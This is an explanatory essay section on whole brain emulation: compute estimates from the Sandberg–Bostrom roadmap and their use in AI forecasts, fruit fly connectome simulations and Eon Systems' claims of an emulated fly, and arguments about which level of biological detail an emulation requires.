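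All these dates come only from runs that succeed. In 20% of runs the price curve levels off too early and the hardware never becomes good enough, so by 2064 only about 40% of all runs have produced an emulation. The model also assumes that scans can capture what matters and that neuroscientists will eventually learn to interpret them. Sandberg acknowledges that the inputs are largely his own guesses.

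The order in which hardware and neuroscience become ready matters as much as the date of the first human emulation. If hardware comes last, people will have plenty of warning because emulations of smaller animals will already be running. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may be sudden, and computers may by then be cheap enough to run thousands of emulations or more for $1 million.

Robin Hanson, an economist who attended the 2007 workshop, objected to the price curves in an earlier version, which used a different dataset and had a median of 2059. In those curves, the cost of computing approached a permanent floor by about 2040. Hanson found it implausible that the cost would soon stop falling for good while still far above the cost of doing the same work with biological brains. He added that a budget that never grows implies an end to economic growth. The $1 billion cap already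 looks low, since the 100,000 H100s in one cluster built by the AI company xAI cost about $2.8 billion at Epoch AI's price for 2024.

The floor matters a great deal. With the earlier dataset, 51% of runs never reach an emulation, compared with 20% in the later version. In an appendix to the later version, Sandberg removes the floor and fits a plain exponential, which eventually reaches any requirement. But the median moves later, to 2115, with quartiles of 2101 and 2129, because a single exponential fitted to the whole history of computing misses the faster progress after 2000. Fitting only the recent decades would give earlier dates, but Sandberg points out that choosing where the trend starts can produce almost any growth rate. Hanson's objection is therefore a good reason to raise the probability of eventual success, but it doesn't establish when success would come.

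The 2115 date may also reflect a unit error. Sandberg describes 10^27 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) as roughly the requirement for level 7 (proteome), but the roadmap's figure is 10^26 FLOP/s, or about 10^20 MIPS. If the program compares requirements in FLOP/s with prices in MIPS, it overstates the computing needed by a factor of about a million. On the roadmap's commodity trend, $30 million buys the 10^22 FLOP/s for level 5 in about 2059, and a million times more in about 2097. The error might be only in the text, but if it is also in the program, the model's hardware dates are decades too late and its 20% failure rate is too high.

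### Use in forecasts of AI

AI forecasters used the roadmap's numbers to estimate when computers would match the brain, but some of the dates got mixed up. In an early draft of a paper, Luke Muehlhauser and his co-authors wrote that there would be enough computing capacity for level 4 by 2019 and for level 6 (metabolome) by 2029. However, 2019 is the supercomputer date for processing, while 2029 is the date for memory. A reader of the draft pointed out that the processing date for level 6 is 2044. AI Impacts lists the correct pairs of dates for levels 4 to 6 beside the roadmap's computing requirements, but it also repeats the $1 million label on the supercomputer dates.

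Carlsmith's report, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead estimates how much computing power would be enough for a machine to match the brain's performance at tasks, assuming it has suitable software. Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21.

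These numbers are lower than the roadmap's for two reasons. First, an emulation has to reproduce a particular brain's inner workings, including whatever stores that person's memories. A system that only has to match the brain's performance can leave out mechanisms that don't affect the results, or use substitutes that need less computation. Second, the two works count operations differently. At level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse 1,000 times a second. Carlsmith counts operations only when a spike crosses a synapse, which happens 10^13 to 10^15 times a second across the brain, at 1 to 100 operations each time. A computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could therefore be powerful enough for human-level AI but far too slow for an emulation.

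Carlsmith warns that we can't predict when AI will arrive from hardware estimates alone, because someone also has to create the software. In machine learning that means training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. One image classifier he mentions used about 10^10 operations to label a picture and about 10^19 to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra built on his analysis in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". Cotra used brain-based estimates to guess how large a transformative AI system would have to be, calculated how much computing its training would take, and projected when someone could afford it. The median projection was around 2050.

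Both works are now mainly of historical interest. Forecasters in 2026 rely mostly on measurements of AI systems themselves, such as the length of the tasks they can complete, and on estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Why the dates are lower bounds

A date for affordable hardware does not predict when anyone will have a brain model to run on it. Sandberg and Bostrom call their dates the "earliest possible", and they discuss scanning and interpretation at length elsewhere in the roadmap. But they also name raw computing power as one of the two factors most likely to hold emulation back, along with money for large scanning facilities.

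Enough computing power does not seem to guarantee an emulation, even of a small animal. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computers were already powerful enough to emulate a honeybee's 950,000 neurons in fairly fine detail. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, yet nobody has a good emulation of it.

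Researchers lack the data to set the many adjustable numbers in a neuron model, such as how strong each synapse is and how fast the cell recovers after firing. Zanichelli and colleagues describe current models as "severely data-constrained". Very few datasets combine a wiring map with activity recordings from the same animal, and many different settings often fit the recordings alone equally well. The best recordings of the worm cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes. In mammals, optical methods can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 2 × 10^7 readings per second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 1.7 × 10^13 readings per second.

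In Sandberg's 2014 model, hardware was the last thing to arrive in more than half of the runs. Later evidence suggests that data is more likely to arrive last, unless emulation turns out to need one of the finer levels. Schons's forecast starts from the data. If researchers first succeed in emulating a brain with under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not be a copy of any one person.

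A 2026 assessment that relies heavily on the 2025 report concludes that, on that schedule, advanced AI will probably come before emulation, and that emulation would probably still take a year or more after AI matches people at most work. Such an AI could take over tracing neurons in images and designing experiments. But lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can test how they behave, preparing a human brain for scanning takes several weeks, and a careful team would want to scan and emulate at least one mouse before a human. These delays are rough estimates, and a very capable AI might avoid some of them. Schons is also sceptical that AI will speed up every stage, because so much of the work is handling tissue.

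In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation, unlike AI, had a well-defined goal that extrapolations of existing technology might reach, and that there was no clear way to tell how far away AI was.

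## Which level of detail would be enough

In the roadmap's table, level 6 (metabolome) requires ten million times as much computing as level 4 (spiking neural network), which adds 45 years to the date on the commodity price trend. With the corrected figure for level 4 and the lowest plausible one for level 6, the difference is still a factor of about ten thousand, or 25 years. No other input changes the computing estimate as much, and the range that workshop participants favoured, levels 4 to 6, spans the whole difference.

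### The roadmap's list of complications

Sandberg and Bostrom list thirteen features that a simple brain model might leave out. For each, they informally estimate how likely an emulation is to need it and how hard it would be to include.

| Feature | Needed? | Difficulty if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic adaptation (short-term changes with use) | Very likely | Minor |
| Undiscovered neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor |
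| Undiscovered ion channels | Very likely | Minor |
| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor |
| Volume transmission (signals that diffuse between cells) | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Chemical environment of the body | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and remodelling of old ones | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia (brain cells other than neurons) | Possible | Minor |
| Ephaptic effects (neurons affecting neighbours through electric fields) | Possible | Medium |
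| Dynamical state (activity at the moment of scanning) | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Analog computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| True randomness | Very unlikely | Medium to profound |

The ratings are convenient, since every feature rated very likely to be needed is easy to include, and every feature that would pose profound problems is rated very unlikely. But the reasons behind them are mostly decent. People recover from comas, and from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity has stopped, so an emulation that started without the brain's momentary activity would probably lose only its most recent memories. Glia affect nearby neurons and could increase the computer memory required tenfold or more, but their calcium signals take seconds, so the computing requirement would grow much less. Electric fields seem to matter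 only in a few places, because fluid and insulation separate most neurons.

The "minor" rating for unknown neuromodulators is harder to accept. Researchers knew of more than 200 neuromodulators in 2008, and a count of receptors with no known transmitter suggested that about 50 transmitters were still undiscovered. Adding another chemical to the software is easy, but modellers also have to measure its effect on each kind of neuron, which Sandberg and Bostrom themselves call "a sizeable challenge".

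Many of these processes are slow, and the table of levels doesn't show how much computation that could save. The estimate for level 7 (proteome) assumes 10,000 updates per second for every protein, while gene expression changes over minutes to hours. Updating gene expression once a minute would take 1/600,000 of the computation. An emulation might therefore need some of the detail of a fine level but not that level's computing power.

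### Fruit fly models with simple neurons

Sandberg and Bostrom give one good reason to doubt that level 3 (analog network population) is enough. People recognise what they see faster than a neuron's firing rate can be averaged. The case for level 4 is better. They think a handful of state variables per synapse would cover most of the learning effects observed in experiments. They also cite a review finding that neuron models with only a few compartments can perform most of the computations known to matter biologically, except possibly some processing in dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs.

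The best evidence that a simulation can achieve a lot with simple neurons comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses from a map of an adult fly's brain. Each model neuron is an integrate-and-fire neuron that gradually leaks charge, and its predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The electrical constants came from earlier work, and the team adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse on the next neuron's voltage.

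Researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in a model of the fly brain and watched a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. The motor neuron fired in every run with the measured wiring, but in 1 run out of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one at a time, in living flies. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did.

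Of the 164 predictions the team tested, 91% were right. That is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, so a rule that always answered "no" would have scored 87% on that part. Without the light experiment, 84% of the model's predictions were right, and some of its successes were surprising. For example, earlier work had suggested that one class of taste neuron attracts flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons suppress feeding but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, can't override a strong sugar signal. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

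In the model, inhibiting a neuron that would normally be active has no effect, because every neuron is silent until something excites it. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea. When the team disabled a gene that these cells need to process neuropeptides (small proteins that act as slow chemical signals), feeding changed in the same way as when they silenced the cells. The model leaves out long-range neuropeptides, cell shapes, hunger and direct electrical junctions between neurons. Its synapses never change, so it lacks even some of what level 4 includes.

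Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used model neurons that don't fire pulses. Many real neurons in the early part of a fly's visual system don't either, so adding pulses there would make the model less accurate. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, and nearly every neuron is represented by a single voltage. They took the wiring from connectome data and set the other 734 parameters by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

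They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types already known to prefer either brightening or darkening. The networks also correctly identified T4 and T5, the two families of neurons that first detect the direction of motion, but predicted the wrong response for one of the main cell types that feed into T5.

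Removing information from the model helped show which details mattered. With the full wiring but random values for the other numbers, it still predicted brightness preferences well but direction poorly. With only the wiring between cell types, and not the connections of individual cells, it predicted poorly even after training. It also predicted poorly when all excitatory cell types were treated as one type and all inhibitory types as another.

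Wiring and training together still left some cells' responses ambiguous. One type of T4 cell preferred upward motion in some of the 50 versions, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The versions that correctly preferred upward motion did best at the task, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316 for the downward group. A recording from that cell type would be enough to choose between the groups, and would also settle the responses of two cell types that feed into it. At least for this circuit, recordings therefore seem more urgent than finer neuron models.

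Neither fly model tests whether level 4 can preserve an individual. Shiu and colleagues took their wiring from one fly and tested the predictions on others, so their correct predictions concern what flies have in common. Both models also simulate fast responses to stimuli, and neither has to learn or remember anything.

### Claims of an emulated fly

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the startup connected both models to a simulated body with 87 joints. In its video, the simulated fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, then eats. The Decoder reported the announcement in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, and Futurism quoted co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as saying that no earlier whole-brain emulation had linked sensing to movement in this way.

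The company's technical account is much more modest. The team includes Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model. Every 15 milliseconds, the software sends sensory signals to the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, of which a real fly has more than 1,000. The team chose by hand how strongly each of those few neurons affects, for example, turning speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then generate the leg movements. The visual model runs, but Eon Systems calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

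The demonstration adds little evidence about which level of detail would be enough, because the brain model had already reproduced the feeding and grooming responses without a body, and the realistic walking comes from the trained controllers. Eon Systems also warns that the result does not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's whole range of behaviour.

People posted more demonstrations, including videos of fly brains playing computer games, after the release of a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code and found that most of the demos he could check had no full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demo said it was overtrained on one track and didn't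 work on others. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

### Dendrites and signals outside synapses

A level 4 model usually adds up all of a neuron's inputs at a single point. In a real neuron, inputs can interact within the dendrites before they reach the cell body, so parts of one neuron act like small neural networks. Sandberg and Bostrom think it is possible that no single-point model can capture this. If so, an emulation would need at least some of the compartments of level 5 (electrophysiology).

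But a complicated part may have a functional description that takes little compute to run. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that modellers can typically simplify a neuron with thousands of compartments to one with far fewer while keeping its responses similar. The errors grow gradually as modellers remove compartments, and there is no established rule for how many are enough. It may also be possible to simplify synaptic chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work suggesting that many of the roughly 200 chemicals involved in synaptic change are redundant ways of doing a few jobs, such as starting a change and maintaining it.

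Modellers have to show that a description that needs less compute is accurate enough. To do so, they need a detailed model or good recordings to compare it with, and the comparison covers only the inputs they tried. A simplified neuron could match the original at first and stop matching after a week of learning.

Genetics provides another argument for finer detail. Linssen and Koene point to the gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. A common variant of this gene is associated with better working memory, so molecular differences between people can affect how they think. But a model might capture this difference with one number, the rate at which dopamine disappears, without simulating the enzyme.

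Signals that travel outside synapses are a more direct problem for models built from wiring maps. Shiu and colleagues cite recent work on the worm *C. elegans* in which the wiring diagram alone poorly predicted how activity spread between neurons. They attribute this to signalling outside the synapses, and expect their own method to work badly in circuits that rely on it. If wiring isn't enough in a nervous system of about 300 neurons, it would be surprising if it were enough in a human brain.

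This is an argument for adding something to level 4, but the addition may need fairly little memory and compute. Suppose the software divides the brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide and tracks the concentrations of 200 signalling chemicals in each. Given the brain's volume, there would be 1.4 × 10^12 cubes. (Sandberg and Bostrom also use this figure, but in one place they give 1.4 × 10^18.) At one byte per concentration, storage takes 280 terabytes, compared with 8,000 for the synapses at level 4. Updating each concentration 1,000 times per second, with ten operations per update, takes about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, less than the corrected figure for level 4.

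Cubes ten micrometres wide may be too coarse for chemicals that cells and narrow gaps keep close to where they start. Cubes one micrometre wide would need a thousand times as much computation. Getting the data may be harder than simulating cubes of either size, because the modellers would need to know which cells release and detect each chemical. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy, which produces the most detailed wiring maps, captures very little molecular information.

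### Does a brain have a cut-off at all?

The physicist Richard Jones, among others, objects to emulation on principle. Engineers design computers with a clean digital layer, so that small changes in a chip's voltages don't change the bits. But the brain evolved, and evolution can use any physical effect that helps an animal survive, including the quirks of particular molecules. An emulation may therefore have to model the brain down to its molecules.

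Sandberg and Bostrom argue that noise limits one kind of detail an emulation needs, the precision of its stored signals. Storing a signal with M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log10(2^M) decibels, or 6 decibels per bit. Recordings of the electrical field around neurons show fluctuations of about a millivolt or more, over background noise of tens of microvolts. If the signal is 100 times as large as the noise, seven bits are enough, because finer differences disappear in the noise. A brain that depended on exact continuous values would have to protect them from this noise, and nobody knows how it could.

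However, noise limits only how precisely a model has to store each variable, not which variables it needs. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas leaving out a mechanism can push the result in the same direction every time. An emulation that stored voltages to seven bits but left out neuropeptides could be wrong in ways the original brain never would be.

The noise argument gives good reason to expect that a level coarser than level 10 (stochastic behaviour of single molecules) would be enough. Brains work reliably even though their molecules jostle at random, so most brain functions must tolerate a lot of variation in what individual molecules do. The argument doesn't help much in choosing between levels 4 and 7, where Jones's objection still applies.

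Some physicists have proposed that the mind depends on quantum effects, which would move the cut-off down to level 11 (quantum). Sandberg and Bostrom cite Max Tegmark's estimate that quantum superpositions in a neuron's ions and microtubules (protein tubes inside cells) break down within 10^-20 to 10^-13 seconds, at least ten orders of magnitude faster than neural activity. Supporters reply that some mechanism might protect the superpositions, but there is no evidence that the brain uses them, and no known brain phenomenon seems to require them.

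### Letting tests set the level

Linssen and Koene doubt that there is a single right level of detail. The right scale for a model depends on its purpose, and the builders of an emulation have to choose the number of compartments, the time-step, the numerical precision and the chemistry separately. Linssen and Koene find the level of whole cells plausible at first sight, but they would use tests to decide where to add detail.

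Some of their tests compare the model's activity with a brain's, for example in the timing of spikes and the correlations between neurons. These can expose errors caused by the software itself, such as neurons firing together when they shouldn't because the time-step is too long. Other tests compare the emulation with the person, using memory tasks, language, planning puzzles and questions about private memories. The emulation should perform as the person would, even if that means doing poorly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

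This is a sensible way to tune an emulation that already exists. But nobody has agreed on a set of tests or on what counts as passing, and Linssen and Koene accept that even a comprehensive set could miss something. They also assume that emulation is feasible, so their proposal doesn't answer Jones. Detailed scanning also destroys the brain, so if the tests later show that a model needs neuropeptides and the scan didn't record them, the brain can't be scanned again.

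### How an experiment could find the cut-off

Zanichelli and colleagues regard the question as strictly empirical and propose starting with a "detail-first" strategy in the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Researchers would collect activity recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual animals, in far more detail than an emulation is likely to need, so that they could then find out which details matter.

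In one version of the experiment, researchers would build several models of the same small nervous system, from level 3 to level 6 or 7. They would fit each model to part of the recordings and test it on the rest, including the animal's responses when an experimenter switches particular neurons on or off. They could also add features one at a time, such as dendrites, electrical junctions or neuropeptides. The level at which extra detail stops improving the predictions would be a candidate for the cut-off.

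A plateau could be misleading, because a finer model has more unknown parameters and might predict no better than a coarse one simply because there is too little data to fit them. Modellers can check for this with an artificial brain whose workings they already know. Lappalainen and colleagues ran a small version of this check on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied only the wiring of each network, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of the two. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections were present. It fell to 0.38 when 80% were present, but rose above 0.9 when the copy also had rough estimates of the connection strengths. A similar check could show whether an experiment has enough data to detect the effect of dendrites or neuropeptides.

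Synapses can grow or disappear within hours or days, and dendrites change over months. The recordings would also have to last long enough to capture these changes, because a model that predicts the next minute perfectly might still fail to learn as the animal does.

A result from a fly or worm would also apply to humans only in part. If simple neuron models were enough to emulate a fly, human neurons might still need more detail because they are larger and have more complicated branches. If a fly's behaviour depended on chemistry that level 4 leaves out, that would be a stronger reason to expect a human emulation to need such chemistry too.
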